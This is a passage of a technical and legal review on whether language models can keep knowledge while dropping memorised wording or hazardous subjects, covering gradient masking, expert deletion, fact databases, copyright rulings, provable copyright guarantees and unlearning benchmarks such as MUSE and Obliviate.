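Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the general technique of choosing which weights each piece of training data can change. Ghosal and colleagues adapted it for their failed experiment with repeated stories. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed it into selective gradient masking and used it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. In each layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology,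 and treated three kinds of article differently:

- Articles labelled as biology passed through the whole model but changed only the reserved weights.
- For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.
- The remaining articles trained the whole model in the ordinary way.

After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved weights to zero. The second step addresses co-adaptation, which had made the simpler version fail. The model still needed about 5–6% more computing power to reach the same performance on other subjects.

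The usual way to keep a subject out of a model is to filter it out of the training data, but a filter for botany, for example, may miss an article about an explorer that describes the plants he found. Gradient masking handles such errors better because, once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also changes mainly those weights, an effect called absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, leaving 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they removed the weights reserved for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

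They also tested whether the biology was really gone by fine-tuning each model on biology articles until it matched an ordinary model:

| Method | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and the environment | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

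This result would be expected if unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge of biology and gradient masking had removed most of it. But the model had just 254 million weights, and the researchers measured how well it predicted biology articles, not whether it could help someone do something dangerous. They also expect a user could restore some of the missing ability by putting the information in the prompt.

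Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several subjects and to models with up to five billion weights. They added a small module for each subject, which a developer can switch on for some users and off for others. They report results as a compute ratio, where 0.6 means that the model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. When only half the training data had labels, the average ratio for switched-off subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering.

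The ratio can be as high as 0.60 for a subject that a model is supposed to lack because much of predicting a virology paper is predicting English and scientific prose, which the model learns from other texts. Roland and colleagues think this also explains why the ratio falls in larger models, where more of the improvement on a subject comes from specialist knowledge. They warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate two subjects that overlap heavily. They also distinguish their work from *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), the follow-up to memorisation sinks, which isolates many individual facts instead of a few broad subjects.

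These methods require developers to train a model from scratch, but more recent work suggests that this isn't always necessary. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) started with already trained mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks called experts. Their method, REX, copies the experts that hazardous text uses more than ordinary text does, and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text changes only the copies and ordinary text changes only the original experts, while the router learns to send each kind of text to the matching experts. The researchers then delete the copies.

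In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights, deleting certain experts lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points, while accuracy on a general knowledge test changed by less than 3 points. The researchers then put the deleted experts back, fine-tuned the whole model on 250 million tokens of ordinary data and deleted those experts again. The model then scored 42.8% on the biology test, up from 32.4% before the fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning raised the score of a model treated with the best competing unlearning method from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original 83.2%. This test covers further training by a developer who still has the deleted experts, but not fine-tuning by someone who has only the public version.

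REX counts against the strictest version of the view, that separation can't be added to a finished model. But it needs new components and further training, so it supports the broader claim that separation depends on how a model learns. The separation was also incomplete. Some hazardous knowledge stayed in the original experts and in weights that REX doesn't change, and the researchers used a conventional unlearning method to reduce it.

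### Keeping facts outside the weights

Another approach is to store facts in a database and train the model to look them up. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) did this with Wikipedia in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (later retitled with "Limited" in place of "Large"). To produce the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769 in Ajaccio, Corsica to Letizia Bonaparte", a model must have learned that people are born on some date, in some place, to a mother, but it can look up Napoleon's date, place and mother instead of storing them in its weights.

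An annotating model converted such details in about three billion tokens of Wikipedia into 54.6 million database entries, each consisting of an entity, a relation and a value. It also inserted a lookup into the text wherever a value was needed. The training loss excluded the values that the database returned. This resembles goldfish loss, except that the skipped tokens are facts rather than an arbitrary selection. When the trained model writes, it generates a query, receives the closest match from the database and continues.

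A developer removes a fact by deleting its entry. On a standard unlearning test about invented authors, deleting entries made the model behave much like one that had never learned those facts, and the model kept its other knowledge.

The researchers found no general loss of language ability, as their models matched ordinary models of the same size on five tests of language understanding. One of them, with 382 million weights, scored 31.9% for factual precision when writing short biographies, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same articles and 34.0% for Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times as large.

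The models sometimes wrote a bad query or retrieved the wrong entry, so they predicted text less well than they would have with perfect lookups. In a test of completing factual statements, a model with 355 million weights gave the right answer 58.7% of the time. A conventional system that put whole Wikipedia articles in the prompt scored 75.8%, although it did worse on biographies. The database holds only simple facts about named things, so it is poorly suited to long explanations or questions that require several steps of reasoning. The experiments covered only small models trained on Wikipedia, which contains far more neatly stated facts than most writing.

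The design keeps annotated facts out of the weights, but it doesn't prevent recitation. The words around each fact still count towards the loss, so a model could memorise the phrasing of an article and fill in the names and dates from the database. Any fact the annotating model misses also enters the weights in the usual way, so deleting a database entry doesn't remove it.

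## The view that the line can only be drawn in outputs

Memorisation sinks, gradient masking and fact databases all require a developer to decide in advance what a model should store and where. Some lawyers and computer scientists think this is the wrong approach to copyright. Haviv and colleagues want researchers to measure the harms that copyright law recognises, which occur in outputs, and to aim countermeasures at likely infringement instead of memorisation.

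The argument rests on how courts decide infringement. A court compares two works, so no passage infringes on its own. In the Ninth Circuit, the comparison includes whether an ordinary audience would find the works similar in their "total concept and feel". Courts also consider how the similarity arose, because two poets who independently write the same poem can each own the copyright in their own version. The purpose of the copying matters too. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the rap group 2 Live Crew, who copied much of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" for a parody that the Supreme Court treated as fair use, the exception that permits some unlicensed copying. If the same lines can be lawful in a parody and unlawful on a lyrics website, no edit to a model's weights can remove only the unlawful use.

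This argument applies mainly to copyright, because a hazardous procedure is dangerous whatever text it resembles.

### When is a model itself a copy?

If a model's weights contain a copy of a novel, anyone who distributes the weights may be distributing the novel, whatever the model outputs. Lemley and Cooper (2026) report in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that courts paid little attention to this possibility until November 2025, when two rulings reached opposite results. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case brought by a German music-rights society, a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, which also appeared in its outputs. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's images. The two courts applied different laws to different kinds of model, so neither ruling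 refutes the other.

No American court had decided the question when Lemley and Cooper wrote. American courts had generally rejected the broader claim that training a model on a work is enough to make the model a derivative work of it.

Lemley, a law professor, and Cooper, a computer scientist, expect American courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They find little help in the statute or earlier cases, because copyright law has never had to classify stored information that might or might not produce a given text. According to the newsletter Writers Bloc, they place a language model somewhere between a filing cabinet and the alphabet. Their other comparisons include a garden in Chicago, which a court found too changeable to count as "fixed", as the law requires of a protected work, and Microsoft Word,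 which contains the ingredients of every book but not in any meaningful sense.

Suppose a model, given the first lines of a chapter, writes the next page word for word in half of all attempts. Anyone can get the page by asking a few times. If the chance is instead one in a billion, a user would need about a billion attempts and would have to know the page already to recognise it. Under the functional approach, both cases are clear, but there is no obvious cutoff between them.

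The answer also depends on the book and the model. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tried to extract parts of Books3, a collection of books used to train language models, from 13 models with public weights. They extracted substantial parts of at least some books from some of the models, and concluded that both sides in the lawsuits make overly sweeping claims.

The meaning of "straightforward" is also open to dispute. In the Stanford tests of unlearning, researchers recovered much more text after trying about 1,000 altered prompts for each passage. A court might not call that straightforward, even though a program can do it overnight. A company can also make extraction harder by filtering its chatbot's answers, but if it publishes the weights, users can run the model without the filter.

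Lemley and Cooper think their prediction would be unsatisfying as policy, and they suggest changes to the law. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases, although he had no clients by July 2026.) Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann had earlier written *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), which rejects the idea that a model is a neutral tool and that its users bear most of the responsibility for what it reproduces. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that if a model has memorised a work, the work is in the model. Cooper can consistently hold both positions, because the earlier one is a claim about how models work and the later one is mainly a prediction about what courts will do.

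Under the reasoning in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a court could find a copy of a novel in a model's weights and still rule that the model is lawful. Judge William Alsup held in that case that training a language model on books was fair use. In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025), he added that if training reasonably required copies within the model, those copies served the same transformative use.

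### Summaries in the OpenAI litigation

In 2025, a federal court in New York declined to dismiss authors' claims that some of ChatGPT's outputs were substantially similar to their books. The disputed outputs included summaries, such as one of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. The court did not decide whether the summaries infringed or whether they were fair use.

According to Lemley and Cooper, a California court had dismissed a much broader claim in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, where the plaintiffs argued that every output of a model trained on their books was an infringing derivative work. Together, the two rulings suggest that American judges will compare particular outputs with particular books.

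A developer who removes the wording of *A Game of Thrones* from a model may still have to deal with retellings. A one-sentence description of the book would almost certainly be lawful, but a scene-by-scene retelling might not be, and both could draw on the same stored knowledge. Deleting that knowledge would prevent both, so a developer who wants to allow only the description has to judge the text the model writes.

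### Infringement without an infringing output

*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* is the hardest case for the view that copyright can only be enforced on outputs. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in judicial opinions. ROSS built a competing search engine that answered legal questions with passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which anyone may copy. The search engine wrote no text of its own and never displayed a headnote.

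The headnotes were used only in training. The contractor LegalEase wrote about 25,000 memos for ROSS, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions. LegalEase labelled each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant, so that the system could learn what makes a passage a good answer. The writers used thousands of headnotes to frame their questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

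Judge Stephanos Bibas, sitting in the District of Delaware, compared the memo questions with the headnotes and the original opinions. He started with 2,830 headnotes that ROSS's expert had identified as close to the questions. For 2,243 of them, he found the question so similar to the headnote, and so different from the opinion, that no reasonable juror could deny the copying. He held that ROSS had infringed and that its copying was not fair use.

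The Third Circuit affirmed this on September 29, 2026. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that the headnotes had the creative spark that copyright requires. She found no fair use because ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with Westlaw. She described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

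ROSS argued that an internal use of headnotes should be fair if the finished product gives only non-infringing answers. The law professor Matthew Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, found the lower court's view of ROSS's purpose puzzling for a similar reason, since the court acknowledged that the system's output did not reproduce headnotes. But after the appeal, non-infringing outputs don't guarantee that a developer has avoided infringement, and testing only ROSS's answers would not have revealed a problem.

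The ruling is less damaging to the view's claims about models. ROSS's infringing copies were in the training memos, so the court did not have to find a headnote in the trained system. Lemley and Cooper say that the training cases in general concern copies in the training data, which defendants concede, and don't settle whether the model contains a copy. Someone can therefore accept the ruling and still believe that outputs are the only way to tell whether a *model* has taken expression.

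ROSS arguably wanted content from the headnotes, namely which passage answers which question, and it got that content by copying someone else's wording. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*, Thomson Reuters argued on appeal that ROSS could have built its product from the opinions it already had.

### Do headnotes merge with the law?

ROSS also relied on the merger doctrine. Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes to Train AI Legal Search Competitor* reports that the district court briefly rejected this defence because "there are many ways to express points of law". The Third Circuit left that result in place.

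Judge Bibas would protect even a headnote that repeats a sentence of the opinion word for word. He reasoned that an editor who selects a sentence is creative in the same way as a sculptor, who creates something original by choosing which parts of a block of marble to leave. Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025) reports that ROSS asked the Third Circuit to reverse his decision, arguing that the headnotes are not copyrightable.

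*Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025), filed by outside parties supporting ROSS, argued that individual headnotes lack originality and that the merger doctrine would bar copyright protection even if they were original. After the appeal, Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objected that the court had got merger wrong and done a disservice to fair use.

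Some facts in the Third Circuit's opinion favour this objection. Westlaw's editors aim to keep each headnote within 800 characters, must state the law accurately, and generally follow the court's own language, all of which reduces the number of acceptable wordings. But the 2,243 headnotes were the ones that differed substantially from the opinions, so each point of law had at least two wordings, the judge's and the editor's. Samuelson found that courts have usually declined to say how many wordings are enough.

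The same appeals court took a more generous view of copying in April 2026. Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026) reports that the court expected an online research platform's fair use defense for copying building codes to succeed. The platform showed users the codes, whereas ROSS's users never saw a headnote. A measure of how closely outputs match protected text would therefore have wrongly ranked the platform's copying as less defensible than ROSS's.

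Faisal (2026), in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*, reports that the Third Circuit refused on December 2 to rehear the ROSS case, and that ROSS plans to ask the Supreme Court to take it.

### Comparing a model with one that never saw the work

Engineers can't run a court's comparison on every answer a model gives. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposes a mathematical substitute called near access-freeness, based on the rule that copying requires access to the original. If a model is about as likely to produce a text as another model that never had access to the work, any resemblance between the text and the work is probably a coincidence.

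For a copyrighted work, let "safe" be a model trained without that work. A model *p* is *k*-near access-free if, for every prompt *x*, every such work and every possible kind of output *E*,

*p*(*E*|*x*) ≤ 2^*k* · safe(*E*|*x*)

*E* might be "the output is substantially similar to this passage". The number *k*, measured in bits, limits how much more likely the work can make any output. Suppose that the safe model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of one in four, so that it would write the whole passage by chance with a probability of 2^−100. If *k* is 20, the protected model writes it with a probability of at most

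2^20 × 2^−100 = 2^−80

or about one in a trillion trillion.

The same *k* gives much less protection to short strings. A safe model guessing a ten-digit telephone number has a one in ten billion chance of getting it right. Multiplying that by 2^20 (about a million) raises the limit to roughly one in 9,500. Vyas and colleagues intend their measure only for copyright. They point out that leaking a few bits about someone can seriously violate that person's privacy but is unlikely to infringe copyright.

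The guarantee covers only outputs. Vyas and colleagues note that a model could store its entire training set in its weights without violating copyright, provided it never generated anything too similar to the copyrighted works. The guarantee also sensibly accounts for the prompt. If a user pastes in a page and asks the model to repeat it, the protected model may do so because the safe model would too.

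One way to build such a model is to divide the training data in two, with each copyrighted work in only one half, and train a model on each. Whichever work is in question, one of the two models has never seen it. The combined model gives each possible output *y* the smaller of the two probabilities, rescaled so that they add up to 1:

*p*(*y*|*x*) = min{*q₁*(*y*|*x*), *q₂*(*y*|*x*)} / *Z*(*x*)

Suppose that *q₁* recites one poem half the time, *q₂* recites a different poem half the time, and otherwise they write the same ordinary text. Each poem has zero probability under one of the models, so the combined model never recites either. The ordinary text has a probability of one half under both models, and rescaling raises this to 1. Here *k* is only one bit, although each original model had memorised a poem.

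In practice, it is easier to leave a full model unchanged and make the separation only in its outputs, by checking what it writes. Vyas and colleagues' second method draws an answer from the full model, rejects it if it is more than 2^*k* times as probable under that model as under either safe model, and tries again.

Both methods assume that omitting a work from the training data removes access to it, which is hard to ensure. Reviews quote novels and fan sites retell them, so a "safe" model's training data may still contain much of the book. The legal standing of the comparison is also uncertain. Other scholars have objected that a defendant can't escape liability by showing that it would have copied the work from somewhere else.

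### Ideas that appear in only one book

Elkin-Koren and colleagues raise the more basic objection that near access-freeness measures how much a model's output depends on a work, whereas copyright law permits and even encourages dependence on a work's ideas and facts. They make the same objection to differential privacy, a family of training methods that limit how much any single item in the data can affect the result.

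This follows from the inequality, because *E* can be any event, including "the answer explains this book's theory". Suppose a book contains an original theory about an airship disaster, and a model not trained on the book would give the same theory with a probability of 2^−40. With *k* at 20, the protected model can give the theory at most about one time in a million, even in entirely new words, although under *Hoehling* anyone may repeat such a theory.

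The effect is limited, however, because if many books contain an idea, the safe model can learn it from the others. Vyas and colleagues similarly say that an artist's general style can influence a model as long as no single picture influences it too much. The model may also still output short facts. A birthday that the safe model would guess with a probability of one in 30,000 takes only about 15 bits, so a limit of 20 bits wouldn't suppress it. The measure restricts large amounts of information from a single source, whether wording or content, so it may not distinguish a long quotation from a complicated new theory.

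Elkin-Koren and colleagues also considered a possible remedy, in which developers choose a safe model that was trained on the book but uses only what the law allows. But the protected model must stay close to the safe models for every other work too. If any of those models wasn't trained on the book, it will give the book's ideas a low probability, and the protected model will have to suppress them. The remedy therefore works only if the book has influenced all the safe models in a permissible way, and building such models would require separating ideas from expression, which the measure was supposed to avoid.

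The measure can also be too lenient. Andy Warhol based 16 portraits of the singer Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits but not the photograph might reproduce what was original in the photograph. The model would count as safe with respect to the photograph, but its pictures could infringe Goldsmith's copyright.

Elkin-Koren and colleagues would still use measurement to help courts judge how original a work's elements are, by comparing them with similar elements in a large body of other works. They would leave the decision about infringement to the courts.

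### Copying from a description

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, agrees that no formula can replace copyright law but thinks one could still provide a useful guarantee. He shows that near access-freeness does not provide one, because it can allow a user who knows only a work's ideas to copy the work word for word.

His proof uses a deliberately contrived training method, which adds a lookup table from descriptions of ideas to the texts that express them. Suppose that a user describes a book without using any of its wording. The model trained on the half of the data with the book finds the description in its table and returns the book with a probability of 1. The other model would write the book by chance with a probability of 2^−100. Taking the smaller probability for every possible output gives:

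| Output | First model | Second model | Smaller of the two | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The book | 1 | 2^−100 | 2^−100 | 1 |
| Anything else | 0 | Almost 1 in total | 0 | 0 |

The combined model recites the book every time. This doesn't contradict Vyas and colleagues' theorem, because their construction allows *k* to vary with the prompt. Here *k* is 100, so the limit on the probability of recitation is 2^100 × 2^−100 = 1, which rules out nothing.

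Fixing *k* for all prompts prevents this, but the guarantee still covers only one answer at a time, and each answer can leak up to *k* bits. Cohen constructs a model that stays within the limit on every prompt but lets a user reassemble the entire training set from many short answers. Real models aren't built like this, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may work well in many ordinary situations. But the definition allows models like the one Cohen constructs, so a developer can't prove that copying won't happen just by showing that a model meets it.

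### Guarantees for careful users

Cohen's alternative borrows from clean-room design, a practice in reverse engineering. One team gets a specification of a product but never sees the product, so any similarity in what it builds arises independently. Cohen compares what a user would produce using the actual model to what the same user would produce in the clean room, using a model trained without a given work or anything derived from it.

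A training method is (κ, β)-clean if any user who would copy with probability at most β in the clean room copies with probability at most κ when using the actual model. The definition covers everything the user does, including asking many questions and combining the answers. Under mild assumptions, it rules out models that reveal a work's wording to someone who knows only its ideas. It doesn't protect users who set out to copy, since they would have copied in the clean room too.

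Cohen proved that differential privacy provides this guarantee if no protected expression appears in more than one item of the training data. He calls such a dataset golden. In its simplest form, the result is

κ = (*e*^ε *N* + 1)β

where *N* is the number of copyrighted works to which the data gives access, and ε measures how much one item can affect the model. With 20,000 works and ε at 5, a user with a one in a billion chance of copying in the clean room has at most about a 0.3% chance with the actual model. If the user's chance in the clean room is one in a million, the formula gives a number above 1 and so guarantees nothing. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve something between one in a million and one in a billion, so the result is useful only towards the careful end of that range.

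He acknowledges that nobody, not even the user, can check how likely the user was to copy in a clean room. He thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items would be expensive but feasible, and might be enough for fine-tuning, but he sees no hope of building one large enough to train a general model from scratch. He therefore suggests a simpler rule, under which the company pays damages if the copied work appeared too often in its training data. Experts could examine the data and testify about it in court.

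Cohen's guarantee is about outputs, but it depends on how the developer prepares the data and trains the model. Elkin-Koren and colleagues' main objection still applies to it, because differential privacy limits what a model learns from any one work, including its ideas. Cohen accepts this because he is looking for conditions that are sufficient to prevent copying, and a condition can be sufficient even if it is stricter than necessary.

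## Copyright: can the wording be removed and the knowledge kept?

In copyright cases, developers want a model that can't recite a novel but still knows what happens in it. The five views predict different results when someone tries to remove the wording from a finished model:

| View | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Models store meaning separately | Recitation stops, and the model answers questions about the book as well as before |
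| Recitation uses the general machinery | The text stays recoverable, or the model loses other abilities |
| Separation is a matter of degree | Recitation stops and well-known facts survive, but obscure ones suffer |
| Separation must be built in during training | A later edit only suppresses the text, or does damage |
| The line can only be drawn in outputs | The model may still copy plot and characters, so someone has to compare its outputs with the book |

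The shared-machinery view and the view that separation must be built in predict almost the same results for a finished model, so these experiments can't distinguish between them.

### Erasing Harry Potter

In the best-known early attempt, *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama 2 7B behave as if it had never been trained on the Harry Potter books. They aimed to remove its knowledge of the characters and plot as well as the books' wording.

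Eldan and Russinovich rejected gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of each token in the Harry Potter books. If Harry introduces himself in a passage, training the model not to write "Harry" after "my name is" makes it worse at introductions and does little to make it forget the books. Making "Ron" less likely as the name of Harry's best friend makes the model write "Hermione" instead. They therefore needed to replace each token with the one that a model with no knowledge of the books would predict. They estimated these replacements in two ways and combined the results.

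First, they trained a copy of the model further on the books. A token that scores higher in this reinforced copy is probably specific to Harry Potter, so they marked it down:

*v*_generic = *v*_baseline − α · ReLU(*v*_reinforced − *v*_baseline)

Each *v* lists the model's scores for all possible next tokens, α is a positive constant, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose α is 5, the original model scores "Ron" at 10 and "her" at 8, and the reinforced copy raises only "Ron", to 11. The generic score for "Ron" is then 5, which is lower than the 8 for "her".

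Second, they had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books, with bland substitutes such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They recorded what the model predicted after the substituted text, then fine-tuned it to predict the same things after the original text.

The fine-tuning took about one hour on a single processor, compared with 184,000 processor-hours for the model's original training. Afterwards, the model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and said his best friends were a talking cat and a dragon. Its scores on seven general benchmarks fell by at most 2.3 percentage points.

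Other researchers soon found that much of the knowledge was still there. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), a model that seemed to have unlearned Harry Potter correctly identified Harry, Dumbledore and Snape when asked in Russian. This would make sense if the model held the facts in a form that several languages share, and the fine-tuning had mostly stopped English prompts from retrieving them. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) also concluded that removing Harry Potter was harder than Eldan and Russinovich had reported. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) applied the method to invented authors and found that a statistical test could still distinguish the resulting model from one that had never learned about them.

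### Changing one token in six

Copyright law doesn't require a model to forget who Harry Potter is. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Obliviate*, took up the narrower aim of preventing recitation while leaving the model able to discuss the book. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose target tokens at a fixed interval, called the stride. With a stride of 5, the method skips five tokens after each target, so it targets one token in six. It leaves alone any token that the model predicts with complete certainty, because there is no sensible alternative to promote.
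2. At each target, take the model's ten most probable next tokens, delete the one from the original text and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1. If the model gives 90% to the original token, 6% to a second and 4% to a third, the new probabilities are 60% for the second and 40% for the third.
3. Train the model towards these new probabilities. The forget loss measures how far it still is from them.
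4. At all other tokens, train the model to keep its existing probabilities. The maintain loss measures how far it has drifted.

The method minimises a weighted sum of the two:

*L* = λ_f *L*_forget + λ_m *L*_maintain

Both losses use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The ordinary training loss would have been a poor choice for the fourth step, because it would have reinforced the model's memorisation of the remaining tokens. Like goldfish loss, Obliviate makes recitation fail at regular intervals, but it works on a model that has already memorised the text.

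Russinovich and Salem tested four models with six to eight billion weights. They trained each one to memorise ten artificial articles of about 380 words. The longest stretch of matching text averaged more than 360 words before the edit and four or five words afterwards. For passages that the models had memorised in their original training, from books such as *Moby Dick* and the first Harry Potter novel, the longest match fell to between two and five words. These are worst-case results over many prompts of different lengths, taken from different starting points in the text.

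The figures for the artificial articles don't rule out near-copies. If a model changed every sixth word of a 380-word article and recited the rest, the longest match would also be about five words, and there would be about 63 changes. Russinovich and Salem report that the number of word edits between the output and the original rose from five or six to "over 60". But on the real books, the overlap in word pairs also became negligible, which could not happen with a near-copy. Their sample continuation of the Dursley sentence departs from Rowling's text almost at once. It keeps the family on Privet Drive but gives them a son called Donald, who has never gone through the hedge.

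They also searched for short artificial prompts that would make one of the edited models produce the first five sentences of *Harry Potter*. The model now needed prompts longer than the sentences themselves, as it did for reworded sentences it had never seen. This is better evidence of removal than a single failed prompt, but five sentences is a small sample. The researchers also didn't report whether further training brought the text back.

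The edit did little harm to general ability. Three of the models lost no more than one percentage point on any of the four benchmarks. Qwen 2.5 7B lost about two points on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, although Russinovich and Salem say that scores stayed within 1% of the original. When they changed every token instead of one in six, one model lost 7% on a test of truthfulness and began to repeat words. The edit did serious damage when they left out the maintain loss.

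The four benchmarks cover academic subjects, common misconceptions and everyday reasoning, not the ten books, so a model could forget the whole plot of *Moby Dick* without scoring lower. Russinovich and Salem intended the model to keep that knowledge and warn that someone could extract it with a series of yes-or-no questions, but they didn't test whether it remained. Obliviate shows that a developer can stop recitation with little loss of general performance, but it leaves open whether knowledge of the books survives.

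### Scoring wording and knowledge separately

Two benchmarks from 2024 measure how much of both the wording and the knowledge remains after unlearning. In one of them, *MUSE*, Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one model on the Harry Potter books and another on BBC news articles, then applied eight unlearning methods. To score wording, they gave the model the start of a passage and measured how closely its continuation matched the original. To score knowledge, they asked it questions that GPT-4 had written about the text. They also trained control models that never saw the text to be forgotten.

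One of the methods was negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the text to be forgotten as a set of bad answers. Let *r* be the probability that the model now gives a passage, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. With the terms rearranged, NPO minimises the average of

(2/β) · log(1 + *r*^β)

Shi and colleagues set β to 0.1. At the start, *r* is 1 and the loss is about 13.9. Once a passage has become ten billion times less likely, the loss is only 1.9 and can't fall much further, so training changes the model less and less. (For a 50-token passage, this means that each token has become about 37% less likely.) With gradient ascent, every further tenfold reduction improves the objective by the same amount, so the model can go on deteriorating.

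The table gives some of the scores out of 100:

| Model | Wording | Knowledge of the target text | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harry Potter** | | | |
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Control model | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| "Who's Harry Potter?" | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| **News** | | | |
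| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Control model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| "Who's Harry Potter?" | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |

Eldan and Russinovich designed their method to erase a whole work, but it came closest to removing only the wording. It reduced recitation of the novels almost to the control model's level and kept 94% of the knowledge score. Shi and colleagues count this as a failure in MUSE because they wanted the knowledge removed too, but a developer worried about copyright would want this result.

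There are two reasons for caution. First, Shi and colleagues used a simplified version of the method that adjusts the probabilities as the model generates text, without changing its weights, so the result shows only that wording and knowledge can be separated in the outputs. Second, on news articles the same method removed two thirds of the target knowledge and about half of the other knowledge. The difference from the Harry Potter result may come partly from the training data. The Harry Potter model was also trained on articles from a fan wiki, and the control model, trained only on those articles, reached about half the original knowledge score.

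NPO with retain-set training gave the opposite pattern. It removed all knowledge of the novels along with the wording, and on news it nearly eliminated recitation while keeping 85% of the target knowledge. But the news model lost more than a quarter of its other knowledge, a greater loss than for the articles it was supposed to forget. That looks more like general damage than a separation of wording from knowledge. The zeros for NPO alone are even weaker evidence of selective forgetting, because that model couldn't answer anything. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) found the same problem with gradient ascent, which made the model's writing collapse and so produced misleadingly good forgetting scores.

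The knowledge score also partly measures wording. For one sample question, about what Aunt Petunia tells her son, the expected answer is her line of dialogue from the book. The scoring counts overlapping words, so a correct paraphrase would lose marks. A model that had lost only the wording would therefore appear to have lost some knowledge.

Newer methods get better overall scores on MUSE. *GROM* (2026) edits four late layers in one step instead of fine-tuning repeatedly. It scores 76.20 on books and 55.93 on news, compared with 70.83 and 49.81 for SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't need the original model for comparison. It also kept more of the other knowledge about Harry Potter than any other method tested. But the overall score doesn't show whether a method removed only the wording or the book's content too, and by MUSE's criteria removing both is better.

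### When keeping the facts counts as success

In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) introduced CoTaEval, a benchmark that rewards a model for keeping the facts in a blocked text. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on news articles, blocked some of them, and compared the model's continuations with the originals using eight measures, from exact matches to similarity of meaning. The first column of figures below is a win rate, the chance that a method reduces copying more than another method picked at random. The other two columns are scores for answering factual questions.

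| Method | Win rate against copying (%) | Facts from blocked articles | Facts from other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 19.6 | 40.5 | 40.6 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 54.1 | 33.4 | 33.0 |
| Exact-match filter | 24.8 | 36.2 | 37.9 |
| Unlearning by gradient difference | 64.1 | 16.9 | 16.2 |
| Unlearning by preference optimisation | 66.2 | 28.3 | 24.7 |

Unlearning reduced copying most, but it also lowered the model's score on facts by roughly 30–60%. A good part of this loss was probably general damage, so it does not clearly show that wording and content are entangled. The score fell about as much on articles that were not targeted for unlearning. If the model stored each article's facts together with its sentences, the score should have fallen more on the blocked articles. The unlearned models also did much worse at ordinary conversation, with scores falling from 4.7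 to 2.4 or lower on a ten-point scale.

A lower score doesn't always mean the model has lost stored facts, either. The prompt instruction not to infringe copyright changed no weights, but the model answered fewer questions correctly with it, including questions about articles that weren't blocked.

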